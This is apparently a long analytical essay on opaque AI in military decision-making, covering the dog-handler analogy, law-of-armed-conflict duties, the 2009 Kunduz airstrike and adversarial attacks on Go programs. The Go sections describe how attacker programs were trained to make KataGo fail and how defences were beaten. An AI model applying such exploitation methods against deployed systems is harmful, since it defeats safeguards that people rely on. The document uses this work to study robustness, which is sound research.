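The philosopher Nathan Wood argues that soldiers should treat opaque AI much as handlers treat dogs. He says soldiers need to predict what a system will do in given conditions, which they can learn to do without knowing its reasons. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, gives the example of a pet dog called Buddy, who has at least six ways of sniffing. Buddy sniffs one way when there might be food nearby, and another, faster way when he knows there is food and wants to reach it first. Wood can tell the difference and puts him on the leash in time. A stranger who has only heard that the second kind is faster will not know what to compare it with. An animal psychologist may understand dogs in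 general much better than Wood does and still be worse at predicting what Buddy will do.

Wood thinks explanations are mainly useful to the engineers who design a system and those who investigate its failures, and less useful to soldiers using it in combat. A short explanation may leave out the factor that is about to cause a mistake, and a complete one would take too long to read. Some explanations are also uninformative. In an example from Rudin, an image-recognition system produced two almost identical heat maps of the same dog photograph, one showing the evidence for a husky and the other the evidence for a flute.

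Wood thinks explanations could even make a system more dangerous by giving people false confidence. An army might assume that anyone with general training can operate any explainable system, or it might treat the explanation as a formality and neglect building an experienced team. Wood cites the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people after its crew mistook the aircraft for a fighter. Wood attributes the disaster to a poor interface, bad communication between units and overconfidence in the ship's combat system, and thinks a more explainable system would not have addressed these causes.

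This is a good argument against expecting much from mechanistic explanations in battle, and it fits the experiment in which clinicians followed a biased model despite explanations that exposed its bias. It is a much weaker argument against giving users the evidence behind a recommendation. The Vincennes crew badly needed correct facts about the aircraft, even though they did not need to know how their computer worked.

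In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood describes how armies could train such handlers. They would join while the developers were still training the system, learn what data it uses, see its mistakes and try to trick or break it. In the field, they would decide when it was safe to use, much as the handler of a combat assault dog decides when to take off the muzzle, and would be responsible for the results. After a failure, they would help the technicians find the cause. Wood also accepts that explanations could help a handler who already knows the system well.

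Simpson would move most of the blame for a failed plan to the institution that tested and approved the system, whereas Wood places responsibility on the handler. Wood's arrangement is fair only if the army gives handlers the access and time they need. A brigade that receives finished software from a contractor has nobody who watched it fail in training. Even a good handler could lose much of their understanding of the system when the contractor updates the software, because they would then be working with something closer to a new dog.

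### How far the comparison goes

Wood acknowledges several differences between dogs and AI. A fault in networked software can affect many weapons at once, while a frightened dog's mistakes don't spread to other dogs. An enemy can also corrupt an AI system's training data or interfere with the system electronically. And although armies want expendable machines, soldiers may become attached to them. One bomb-disposal soldier reportedly ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a damaged robot.

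Another difference matters more to a commander who wants to rely on a planning system. Aldo answered one narrow question, whether certain smells were present, and in training Wheetley could check the answer within minutes. A few hours of practice each week can therefore give a handler hundreds of checked answers a year. The crossing system answers a much broader question, and no one checks its choice of site this way. An officer could use it for years and learn what its recommendations usually look like but not when they are wrong.

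Experience does not guarantee good judgement, even with dogs. Some of the handlers in the church had up to 18 years' experience with dogs. DeChant and colleagues found no link between handlers' years of experience and their false alerts. *Initial trail selection in mantrailing dogs under double-blind field conditions*, a study of dogs that follow a person's scent, suggests that repeated training may teach them to rely more on their handlers and surroundings without making them better at identifying the scent. Wood concedes that familiarity without some technical knowledge may not be enough for prediction.

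Bomb-dog handlers have a problem similar to the commander's, because they rarely find a bomb. One told Sucher and colleagues about searching some 500 cars without finding any explosives. Handlers make up for this by planting explosives in training. A brigade staff could similarly give the system a map that omits a collapsed track, or reports based on an invented enemy deception, and see whether its recommendation changes when they correct the information. Twenty such trials would help the officer who runs the system learn what it tends to miss, though they would not show that its plans are better than the staff's.

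The comparison with dogs works best for narrow tasks within planning. Software that marks possible gun positions in drone images does a job much like Aldo's, and a patrol or a second drone can often check the result. A good test record and an experienced operator may be enough to justify that check.

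## The law on attacks, and the Kunduz airstrike of 2009

The US Supreme Court accepted a dog's test record as grounds for a search, but an adviser's good record does not by itself meet any of the legal conditions for an attack.

Most of these conditions appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The treaty covers wars between states, but its main rules on attacks have also become customary law, which binds states that never joined and applies in conflicts with armed groups.

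### What a commander must do before an attack

Under Article 57, anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, such as a gun position or an ammunition store. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, point out that a headquarters that chooses when and where to strike can check far more than a patrol that has just been ambushed. If too much doubt remains about whether someone is a civilian, the commander must presume they are.

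Articles 51 and 57 also set out the rule of proportionality, which prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule allows some attacks that the commander expects to kill civilians, but it does not specify how many deaths a given advantage justifies. Because it concerns what was expected before the attack, the number of civilians killed does not by itself determine whether the attack was lawful.

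Even when the expected harm to civilians is not excessive, commanders must choose weapons and tactics that keep it as low as feasible. They must also warn civilians if circumstances permit and take constant care to spare them. Article 51 separately bans indiscriminate attacks, such as bombing an area without aiming at a specific military target.

These rules apply to only part of the river crossing. Choosing the bend over the road site is not an attack, so apart from the duty of constant care, the law leaves that choice to the commander's military judgement. But suppose the system labels a farmhouse on the far bank an enemy observation post and recommends shelling it before crossing at the bend. The commander must then find out, as far as feasible, whether enemy observers are in the farmhouse and whether a family is there too. The system's record of successful crossings does not help answer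 either question.

Article 36 also requires a state, before adopting a new weapon, means or method of warfare, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. It is unclear whether this duty covers software that only gives advice. Sari and Evans argue that such software is not a "means or method of attack" under Article 57, because it does not determine how force reaches the target. They would think differently about a system that sent its chosen targets straight to the weapons, with no decision in between. Article 36 uses similar terms, so a state could plausibly conclude that it has no treaty duty to review the brigade's system.

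### The reasonable commander

The best-known ruling on mistaken judgement in war concerns Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose army retreated through northern Norway in late 1944. Rendulic expected Soviet forces to pursue him, so he ordered his troops to remove the population and destroy their houses. The Soviets did not press the pursuit. In 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted Rendulic on this charge but convicted him on others. The judges accepted that the destruction might look unnecessary in hindsight, but held that they had to judge the situation as it had appeared to Rendulic, who could honestly have thought the destruction urgently necessary.

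Lawyers now usually ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded in the same position. Sari and Evans explain that the commander must consider the information they have and any more they could reasonably obtain, and must take steps to check that it is reliable. A commander who follows a false recommendation does not break the law merely because it was false, but sincerely believing it is not enough if a reasonable commander would have checked it first.

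The law sets no numerical threshold for how sure the commander must be. Sari and Evans note that there is no agreement on whether a high level of certainty means a probability of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98. If the system gives the farmhouse a score of 0.9, the commander cannot look up whether that is enough. The score is also meaningless unless about nine in ten of the buildings that get it are observation posts.

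### Who is liable in law

A commander's own criminal liability depends on what they ordered and what they knew or intended. Ordering an attack on people one knows to be civilians is a war crime, but an honest mistake usually is not, because most war crimes require intent or knowledge. *Algorithmic fog of war* (Kwik and Van Engers, 2021) describes the International Criminal Court's threshold as quite high, because the accused must have known that the violation would occur in the ordinary course of events.

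Superior responsibility concerns crimes committed by other people. Suppose targeting officers keep approving strikes on people they know to be civilians, and their commander hears complaints but does nothing. The commander can be criminally liable for those strikes without having ordered any of them. This doctrine does not fit a bad recommendation from software, because software cannot commit a crime. If the officers honestly trusted the software, they may not have committed a crime either, in which case their commander could not be liable as a superior.

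When a country's armed forces break the law of armed conflict, the country itself has breached an international obligation and may owe reparation, even if no individual is guilty. This state responsibility is the nearest equivalent in international law to Simpson's moral proposal to move blame to the institutions that approve a system.

### What Klein knew at Kunduz

On 3 September 2009, Taliban fighters hijacked two fuel tankers near Kunduz in northern Afghanistan and killed one of the drivers. The tankers got stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz River, about seven kilometres from a German base. The fighters brought in people from nearby villages to siphon off some of the fuel so that the tankers could move again. At 1.49 the next morning, two American F-15s bombed the tankers on the orders of Colonel Georg Klein, the German officer who commanded the base. Among the dead were Abdul Hanan's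 two sons, aged 12 and 8. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021) gives this account.

Nobody has established how many people died. A German parliamentary inquiry found estimates ranging from 14 to 142. An Afghan government commission counted 69 insurgents and 30 civilians, while the United Nations mission counted 74 civilians, many of them children.

Klein explained his decision to members of parliament in February 2010, and the Bundestag's *Stenografisches Protokoll der 6. Sitzung des Verteidigungsausschusses* (2010) records part of his testimony. He feared the Taliban would use the tankers as bombs. A tanker bomb in Kandahar had killed 39 people nine days earlier, and he had received warnings of attacks on German forces. Two of his companies were hours away after a day of heavy fighting. He had at most one other company available, and he thought sending it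 through the villages at night would get soldiers and civilians killed.

Klein's main source on who was at the sandbank was an informant he could not question himself. An intelligence captain spoke to the informant through an interpreter, always outside the command post, and Klein did not know who the informant or the interpreter was. Klein said security rules made it unthinkable for a commander to speak to a source directly. The captain relayed the informant's report that four Taliban leaders were there with their groups and that no civilians were present.

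Klein did check this report. Soon after midnight he turned down a first proposal to strike because he did not yet know enough. He watched live video from an American B-1 bomber, and his air controller estimated that it showed about 70 people. The bomber's crew, who had a better view, reported seeing rifles and rocket launchers. Klein asked whether the captain had other informants or could use electronic surveillance. He also had the captain go back to the informant seven more times, and each time the informant said that only insurgents were present. It was the middle of the night during Ramadan, insurgents dominated the area, and the nearest village was at least 850 metres away.

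Klein's other decisions that night look worse. When the B-1 ran low on fuel, the NATO-led force's headquarters would send replacement aircraft only if its troops were in contact with the enemy. Klein declared that they were, although they were not. The F-15 pilots suggested flying low over the tankers to scatter the people, and he refused. He did not wake more of his staff because he thought they had no information to add. According to The Local's *Klein tells inquiry he ordered Kunduz air strike in a rush* (2010), he told the inquiry that he was in a hurry because he did not know how long the aircraft would be available.

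The informant's descriptions matched the video almost completely, and Klein took this as a sign that the informant was watching the sandbank. That inference was sensible, but the match gave little support to the claim that no civilians were present, because a lying informant would also have described the stuck tankers correctly. The video did not show who was a civilian either, because the Taliban dressed like everyone else. Asking the same man seven more times might have revealed that villagers had arrived since his last report, but it could not have corrected his reports if he was lying or assumed that everyone near the tankers was a fighter.

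### What the prosecutor asked and decided

Germany's Federal Prosecutor General opened a criminal investigation of Klein and the air controller in March 2010 and closed it five weeks later. He mainly examined what Klein had believed when he gave the order and how many people the strike had killed or injured. He questioned both men and two other soldiers who had been in the command post, and compared their accounts with the video and the radio traffic. He found it credible that everyone in the command post had believed only insurgents were at the sandbank.

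He could not determine the number of victims because local religious customs ruled out exhuming bodies or testing DNA. He estimated that about fifty people were killed or injured, significantly more of them Taliban than civilians. He also decided that the number could not be used as evidence of what Klein had expected.

To commit a war crime under German law, Klein would have had to intend excessive harm to civilians. He had expected no civilian harm, so the prosecutor concluded that the question of proportionality did not arise. Klein was at greater risk of liability under the ordinary criminal law on murder. The prosecutor found that the elements of murder were present, and that Klein escaped liability only because the strike was lawful under international law.

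The prosecutor therefore had to consider whether Klein's belief was reasonable as well as honest. He noted that the informant had given reliable information a few days before, the captain trusted him, and his reports matched the video. In the prosecutor's view, Klein had no reason to suspect civilians were there, and no further reconnaissance was possible in time. The law did not require absolute certainty. Klein had also taken precautions by choosing the smallest bombs available, against the pilots' advice, and fuses that limited the bombs' effect. The prosecutor added that even if Klein should have expected several dozen civilian deaths, these would not have been out of all proportion to the military advantage.

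The finding that nothing more could be checked is open to doubt, because the pilots had offered a low pass. Rešlová's *ECHR, Hanan v. Germany*, a teaching case that reproduces much of the judgment, asks students whether that pass could also have helped verify the target. The prosecutor treated it only as a possible warning, which Klein could omit because it might have let the fighters escape. That reasoning is fair for the strike's aim of killing Taliban fighters, but weaker for its other aim of destroying the tankers, because they were still stuck.

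Other bodies judged Klein more harshly. According to a newspaper report cited in DW's *Afghanistan fallout* (2009), a preliminary NATO review found that he had overstepped his authority and misjudged the situation. The parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2011 that he had partly broken the NATO-led force's rules of engagement, and that the strike was not proportionate and should not have gone ahead. But it called his decision comprehensible, because he had acted to the best of his knowledge to protect his soldiers. The inquiry's members could not agree on his accountability, according to DW's *Inconclusive probe*. The prosecutor considered the rules of engagement irrelevant to whether the strike was lawful, since the force had adopted them voluntarily and they protected civilians more than the law required.

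### What the European Court held

Abdul Hanan complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Germany had not investigated his sons' deaths effectively. The case was about the investigation, not the legality of the strike (Verfassungsblog, 2021), so the judgment does not establish that Klein acted lawfully.

The Court first held that Germany had to investigate to the standard of the European Convention on Human Rights, although the deaths occurred in Afghanistan. International law already obliged Germany to investigate a possible war crime by its own soldiers, and Afghanistan could not prosecute them because Germany had kept exclusive jurisdiction over its troops. On the merits, the Court unanimously found no violation. It accepted that the prosecutor had established the facts reliably, including how Klein verified the target.

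The judges' one criticism was that Klein had taken part in some of the early interviews and visits in Afghanistan, even though the investigation concerned his own order. They decided that this had not ruined the result, because evidence that nobody could tamper with, such as recordings of the radio traffic and thermal images from the aircraft, supported the finding about what he had believed.

In *European Court of Human Rights judgment on Germany's responsibility in the Kunduz airstrike* (2021), ECCHR, a human rights organisation that supported Hanan, welcomed the duty to investigate but said it was disappointed with the outcome. Germany paid 5,000 dollars for each of 91 people killed and 11 injured, without accepting a legal duty to pay. In 2016 its Federal Court of Justice ruled that relatives had no right to compensation.

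### A black box in the informant's place

Suppose Klein had relied on a decision-support system instead of an informant. The system gives a high probability that the people on the sandbank are insurgents and displays "no civilians detected", without giving reasons. An investigator could still establish what Klein believed, which was the question that decided the war-crime case. The investigator could check the software's log to see what had been on the screen, and the soldiers in the command post could testify that everyone trusted it. Klein would still have lacked the intent to harm civilians.

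An opaque system could therefore make a conviction less likely. Kwik and Van Engers worry that opacity may protect users and designers by keeping them ignorant. They give the example of an American trader convicted of manipulating a market with software that placed false orders. The prosecution could prove intent because a witness said the trader had asked for software that did this. If he had only told a learning system to maximise profit, and it had learned to place false orders by itself, the prosecution would have lacked that proof.

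The output "no civilians" would also have prevented any weighing of civilian lives. Sari and Evans, like the German prosecutor, conclude that proportionality matters only when the people planning an attack expect to harm civilians. One wrong output can therefore remove this legal safeguard. The villagers would then have been protected almost entirely by the duty to verify the target.

It might be more reasonable to trust a black box than it was to trust the informant. The evidence for the informant's reliability was the captain's opinion and recent dealings that had gone well. An army could test software on thousands of night-time videos and measure how often it mistook villagers for fighters. But the tests would have to include scenes like the one at the river, where fighters had brought villagers to work beside them, and not just armed patrols and farmers in daylight.

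Klein believed the informant got his information by watching the sandbank. Hanan's lawyers later alleged that the informant had not been there, but a German court found that they had not supported this with suitable evidence. A system that recorded its inputs could easily settle such a dispute. Its record might show that the assessment came from the aircraft's camera at 1.30 and from telephone signals an hour earlier.

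If the system had shown only a score, Klein could not have known whether it used anything besides the video he was already watching. In reality, he compared the video with the account of a human source who had apparently seen the sandbank independently. Software that analysed the same video would have matched it on the tankers even if it was bad at recognising civilians, so the match would have been worthless as a check.

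Klein could also have asked the informant new questions through the captain, such as who was carrying the fuel cans and how he could tell that those people were fighters, but accounts of that night mostly describe Klein repeating the same question. Running a black box seven more times on the same images would help even less, because it cannot add a new detail, as the informant could have done if he had recognised a neighbour.

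After a wrong recommendation, investigators would also want to know why it was wrong. The Kunduz investigators learned little about why the informant was wrong, and the evidence the prosecutor listed includes no interview with him. With software, engineers could at least rerun it on the saved images and see which changes altered the answer. Kwik and Van Engers consider such an inquiry part of the state's duty to prevent further violations, since the same fault may affect every unit using the software.

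The Kunduz case weakens the claim that a commander must understand how an adviser reached a conclusion, because German prosecutors accepted Klein's reliance on a man whose identity he did not know. But they accepted it partly because Klein had asked questions and compared the answers with other evidence. A commander who only read a score from a screen could give prosecutors much less justification for relying on it.

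### Where the legal scholars differ

In the Lieber Institute article on targeting, Sullivan argues that each of the main rules requires a commander to have reasons. He expects software to be good at recognising enemy forces by their status, for example as members of an army. Identifying civilians who have lost their protection by taking a direct part in the fighting is harder, because there is no agreed definition of direct participation and a commander must decide honestly from all the relevant facts. Proportionality depends partly on the military value of an attack, which keeps changing with plans and circumstances, and Germany has said that military advantage cannot be calculated in the abstract. The rule on precautions requires a commander to verify a target, which is hardly possible without knowing what information led the system to choose it.

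This argument strongly supports giving commanders the evidence behind a recommendation, such as a radio transmission from the farmhouse roof at six o'clock. It gives less support to requiring a mechanistic explanation. Sullivan also wants commanders to know how the system weighed such facts. Knowing this would matter a great deal if the system itself judged whether civilian deaths were excessive, but much less if it only reported facts for the commander to weigh.

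In *Algorithmic fog of war*, Kwik and Van Engers consider the whole life of a system. Before a state adopts a weapon, its testers must predict how the weapon will behave, and opacity makes hidden weaknesses harder to find. A commander using the weapon must foresee what it will do in that place against that enemy. If something goes wrong, investigators must find the cause and who was responsible. Kwik and Van Engers conclude that a state arguably could not meet all these obligations with a fully opaque system.

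Kwik and Van Engers want most interpretation of algorithms to happen during development, so that the army can tell commanders about known weaknesses and forbid certain uses. They do not expect commanders to examine algorithms in battle, when there is no time and commanders usually lack the expertise. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Kwik and Van Engers report that its operators did not know about the system's weaknesses because too little effort had gone into finding them during design.

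Their argument mainly concerns physical weapons, and they explicitly exclude purely digital systems that support tactical decisions. It applies only partly to software that advises a commander, because a person can still check the advice before anyone fires. *Techno-legal tinkering in war*, Klonowska's University of Amsterdam thesis (2026), deals specifically with decision-support systems and humanitarian law.

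Kwik and Van Engers later argued, in *Performance or Explainability?* (2023), that the law sets a minimum for both performance and explainability, and that a state choosing between models that meet both should put performance first. The Asser Institute (2024), a research centre for international law, explains that lower accuracy in a weapon leads to more mistakes, and that lower explainability makes it harder to hold the weapon's users to account.

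In an invented example, an army has three models that correctly identify military vehicles 85, 92 and 96 percent of the time, and the legal minimum is 90 percent. The first model is the easiest to explain but is not accurate enough. If the third is too opaque to meet the minimum for explainability, the army should choose the second. If the second and third both meet the two minimums, it should choose the third, even though the second is easier to explain. This is close to London's view that accuracy should generally come first, but London sets no minimum for explainability. The minimums are hard to identify because the law gives no percentage for either, and a model could reach 92 percent overall while doing far worse on the vehicles that matter most, such as ambulances.

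In his June 2026 Lieber Institute article on black boxes, which sets out ten questions, Boothby doubts that trust has to be all or nothing. He expects states to set different thresholds for different uses. They might require complete confidence for a decision to use nuclear weapons, and a high level of confidence for most other uses of force. Test results could then justify using an opaque system for some purposes but not others. He also wants testers to find out whether a system reliably warns its operator when it is not working as designed, for example because an enemy has hacked it.

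Boothby agrees that a fair comparison between AI and people must include human error, but thinks that we can usually identify and understand a person's mistakes and learn from them. With AI, that may be impossible or take too long. The Kunduz case only partly supports his view. Investigators established what Klein had believed and why, but the published evidence does not show why the informant said that there were no civilians.

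Boothby's view that commanders may assume an issued system is lawful is compatible with Sari and Evans's position that a commander's duties remain the same however the system works, because the assumption does not extend to any particular attack. The assumption is weaker for advisory software if states decide that Article 36 does not require them to review such software.

Sari and Evans test their view on a hypothetical case from a set of training cards that a British government laboratory helped to develop. A commander launches an urgent strike on the recommendation of an AI system that used flawed data about civilian movements, and the strike causes excessive civilian harm. They say the commander could have complied with the law in either of two ways. The commander could have relied on the system, with good grounds for thinking it could verify targets to the legal standard, while also considering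 other available information. Or the staff could have reviewed the output themselves, which might have meant collecting and assessing the intelligence again and losing the time the software had saved.

Sari and Evans compare relying on the system without such grounds to flipping a coin, and warn that it could make the attack indiscriminate. The comparison is too harsh for a system that has passed relevant tests, since a coin is right only half the time. They let commanders rely on the engineers, testers and trainers who worked on the system instead of testing it themselves. For a factual question such as how many people are in a building, test results showing that the system is reliable could therefore provide much of the reassurance Sari and Evans ask for.

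They are much stricter about proportionality. They say the commander must understand, review and accept the system's exact factual and legal reasoning, unless there is reason for absolute confidence in its ability to judge proportionality. Reviewing the reasoning in this way is practically impossible with an opaque model. The commander can avoid the problem by using the software to estimate how many civilians an attack would harm and personally deciding whether that number is excessive.

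Some lawyers hoped technology would remove much of the difficulty. Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, described an American research programme to build AI that could justify its decisions. She suggested that a weapon might be programmed to fire only if its explanation met certain criteria, and that explanations would make it easier to trace responsibility to whoever had delegated the task. Both ideas work only if the explanation matches what the system really did. A weapon programmed this way would be dangerous if it could produce an acceptable explanation for firing at the wrong target.

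### What official policies require

States broadly agree that existing law covers military AI. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly affirmed, by 159 votes to two with five abstentions, that it applies at every stage of a system's life. Official policies are less definite about explanations.

NATO's 2021 AI strategy made "explainability and traceability" one of its principles and called for applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent". Sullivan notes that the revised strategy kept the principles but set no goals for achieving explainability. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is not binding and does not mention explainability. It commits states to transparent and auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation. A state could meet that commitment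 with a well-documented neural network whose individual outputs nobody can explain.

American policy on autonomous weapons, as Salmanowitz described it in 2018, required designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". This standard concerns the commander's role, and how much it requires commanders to understand about the software depends on how one reads "appropriate".

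Britain's main policy document on military AI, Joint Service Publication 936, comes closer to addressing users' needs. One of its five ethical principles, understanding, requires those responsible for a system to identify everyone who works with it and work out how much each group needs to understand. A brigade commander and a software engineer could therefore need different information. Sari and Evans criticise the document for devoting almost 50 paragraphs to ethics and only three to law, and for leaving law out of its passages on assurance, the process of establishing that a system is fit for use.

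Sari and Evans consider this a practical problem as well as a legal one. Private companies now drive much of the development of military AI, and they have no duty of their own to ensure that their products comply with the law of armed conflict. A company might build a targeting assistant that shows only a score, and the ministry might discover after paying for it that commanders need the sources and dates behind each recommendation. The ministry would then need an expensive redesign or risk using a system that does not let commanders meet their legal duties. Sari and Evans want the ministry to decide what the law requires of such systems and tell companies before they start building.

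## Go programs that beat champions and lost to opponents trained against them

Even if a ministry tests a system carefully, the success rate it reports may no longer hold once an enemy looks for ways to make the system fail. The clearest evidence comes from Go. Lee Sedol called Go programs an entity that "cannot be defeated" (quoted in Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023, *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*). But in 2022 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat KataGo, an open-source program stronger than AlphaGo, by copying the method of a program that played like a beginner.

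### A program trained to beat one opponent

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search explores possible continuations. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program only to beat KataGo. This attacker played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict the replies. The researchers allowed themselves to run that network on any position, but not to use its internal settings.

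The first attacker exploited the rule that Go ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computers, and it won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

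When the researchers repeated the training against the corrected program, the new attacker used a completely different method. It won 97 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo looking ahead 4,096 steps per move, a setting at which they estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games when it looked ahead ten million steps, which takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Training this attacker took about 14 percent of the computing that had gone into KataGo.

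The attacker, a program trained to beat KataGo, was bad at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked among the beginners. The attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, but almost any regular player beats the attacker.

### The ring

A Go player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker starts by placing a small group that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it, gradually forming a ring, and the attacker then surrounds the ring over a hundred moves or more. KataGo could still save its stones, usually by capturing the small group in the middle, and Wang and colleagues think someone who had played for a few months might find the right move. But KataGo plays elsewhere until it is too late, and loses the whole ring and the game. Its estimate of its chance of winning typically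 stays above 99 percent for most of the game, and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

Pelrine, the Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then used the same method without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot available on a public server, and also won after giving it a head start of nine stones, which would let a professional beat practically anyone.

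In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one, according to the Chinese news site Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Shin received a head start of two stones and had five hours to think in the deciding game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Most observers had still expected him to lose. Shin needed this help to beat KataGo at ordinary Go, whereas an amateur who knew about the ring could beat an earlier version even after giving it a huge advantage.

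### Three defences

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with rings. Later versions stopped losing to the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against one of these versions, and the attacker won 47 percent of games at 4,096 steps.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on versions of KataGo with more than twice as much of the special practice. Retrained attackers still beat them with larger, differently shaped rings. Another attacker found a new weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and cannot take back what it lost because of a rule against repeating positions. This attack won 91 percent of games when KataGo used 512 search steps, but was less effective when KataGo looked further ahead.

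For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker, trained KataGo to resist it, trained a better attacker, and so on for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo won nearly every game against the attackers it had practised against, but lost most of its games to the next attacker at 4,096 steps. The extra practice also weakened its ordinary play, and it lost 66 percent of its games against the old, undefended KataGo. An army choosing between the two by their results in normal games would therefore have picked the undefended one.

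The third defence replaced the type of network KataGo used, a convolutional network, with a vision transformer. A convolutional network processes the board in small neighbouring patches and combines the results, which seemed a plausible reason for misjudging a ring that spans half the board. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with one, and it reached professional level but had the same weakness.

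The table shows how new attackers did when the defended programs looked ahead 65,536 steps per move.

| Defence | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (May 2024 version) | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 467% |

The last share is so high because the transformer program had little training, while the attacker started from a program that had already been trained extensively. The attacker's additional training took less computing than the transformer program's training.

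Newer work has not settled whether anyone can build a Go program without such weaknesses. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the two kinds of network and cut the probability of a successful attack from 70 to 24 percent. But they measured this on 24 recorded games, in which the opponent could not adapt, and the first two defences that Tseng and colleagues tested also did well against old attackers. KataGo adopted transformers in 2026, and AI Sensei, a company that offers Go analysis, reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that they misread complicated fights less often. Nobody appears to have published a test in which an attacker trains against these networks.

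### An average over the opponents met in testing

A success rate is an average over the situations in the test, weighted by how often each occurred. In war, the enemy can change how often each one occurs. Suppose the brigade's crossing system picks the right site in 84 percent of ordinary cases, but in only 4 percent of cases where the enemy has made a bank look empty. If 5 percent of the exercises include this trap, the system's overall success rate is 80 percent. If a real enemy discovers the weakness and sets the trap in half of all crossings, the same software's success rate falls to 44 percent.

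The testers might never see the problem. If 5 percent of exercises contain a trap, a series of 20 has a 36 percent chance of including none. More exercises of the same kind would help with a weakness that turns up by chance. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) found a network misjudging positions with a rare pattern, in which a player gives up several stones and then captures the stones that took them, possibly because the pattern was too scarce in the training data. Ordinary opponents will seldom produce such a position, so the weakness hardly affects the average result, but an opponent who knows about it will try to produce the position every time.

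Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited its weakness with ring-shaped groups. A good record over years of ordinary use is therefore weak evidence about what a determined attacker will find.

Other games give similar results. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested programs that had learned simplified poker and other games by playing against themselves. An attacker could take away some of their legal moves, much as an enemy might destroy a bridge. Attackers that chose which moves to remove did more damage than random removal. In the poker games, they did 2.2 times as much in a small version and 4.8 times as much in a much larger one. Longer training did not fix the weakness. These games are far simpler than any battle, but the results suggest that random faults in an exercise are a poor substitute for an intelligent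 opponent.

Simpson makes the same point about military exercises, which are not fought against the real enemy. Simpson also expects armies to have to keep reconsidering whether to trust the system as both sides adapt during a campaign. This weakens Simpson's argument for a duty to follow the system, because an army that knows its system plans better than its staff may no longer know this two months later.

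### Whether reasons would have helped

A program found the ring by trial and error, without any explanation from KataGo. People then recognised the pattern in the game records, and the search for a cause came last. Wang and colleagues compared positions that differed by one or two stones, with a complete ring in one and a gap in the other, and found that a few parts of the network responded very differently. Wu suggested that such networks learn a way of judging groups that fails when a group loops back on itself. The convolutional design seemed to be the cause until the transformer failed too, and Tseng and colleagues now suspect training by self-play. The mechanistic explanation is still incomplete years later, so it would have been little use to someone in the middle of a game.

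A simpler kind of reason could have helped. KataGo's network also predicts which player will end up owning each point on the board. If the screen had shown that prediction, it would presumably have marked the ring as safe, and an ordinary club player could have seen that the ring was in danger. The player would need to know which claim about the board the network's confidence depended on, but not how the network worked.

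For the river crossing, that claim might be that the guns above the bend have gone. If the staff know the recommendation depends on it, they can work out how an enemy would fake it and look for signs, such as fresh tracks leading to a nearby wood. With only a score, they have no idea where to look. But the enemy may have emptied the gun positions for the drone to photograph, so evidence helps against deception only if someone thinks to check it and has time.

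Stated reasons can also be wrong. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) describes a language model trained to play Go and explain its moves. Strong amateur players graded its answers and found the move accurate in 96.5 percent of cases but the explanation correct in only 55.6 percent. Some of its remarks, such as the claim that a move establishes "strong positional influence", would fit almost any opening. A commander who judged such advice by its explanations would reject many good recommendations.

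Explanations may also fail when an enemy changes tactics. Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), who work on data science for the Dutch defence ministry, write in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* that explainability often gets worse when the data shift, even for object detection, a fairly narrow task. New camouflage could cause such a shift. Lindelauf and Meerveld still want armies to be able to inspect their systems, which is sensible for finding faults before a war but gives less protection against a deception that has just begun.

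### Commanders are deceived too

In 1944 the Allies used dummy equipment and false radio traffic to persuade German commanders that the main invasion would come at the Pas-de-Calais, and the Germans kept strong forces there after the landings in Normandy. Rejecting a system because an enemy can fool it would be unfair if the same trick would also fool the staff.

Tseng and colleagues propose a good standard for this comparison. They call a system human-robust if a person of ordinary skill, without hindsight, could not take over at any point and consistently do much better. None of the Go programs they tested meets this standard, because amateurs can defend against these attacks almost every time. Under this standard, a failure counts against the software only if people would have avoided it.

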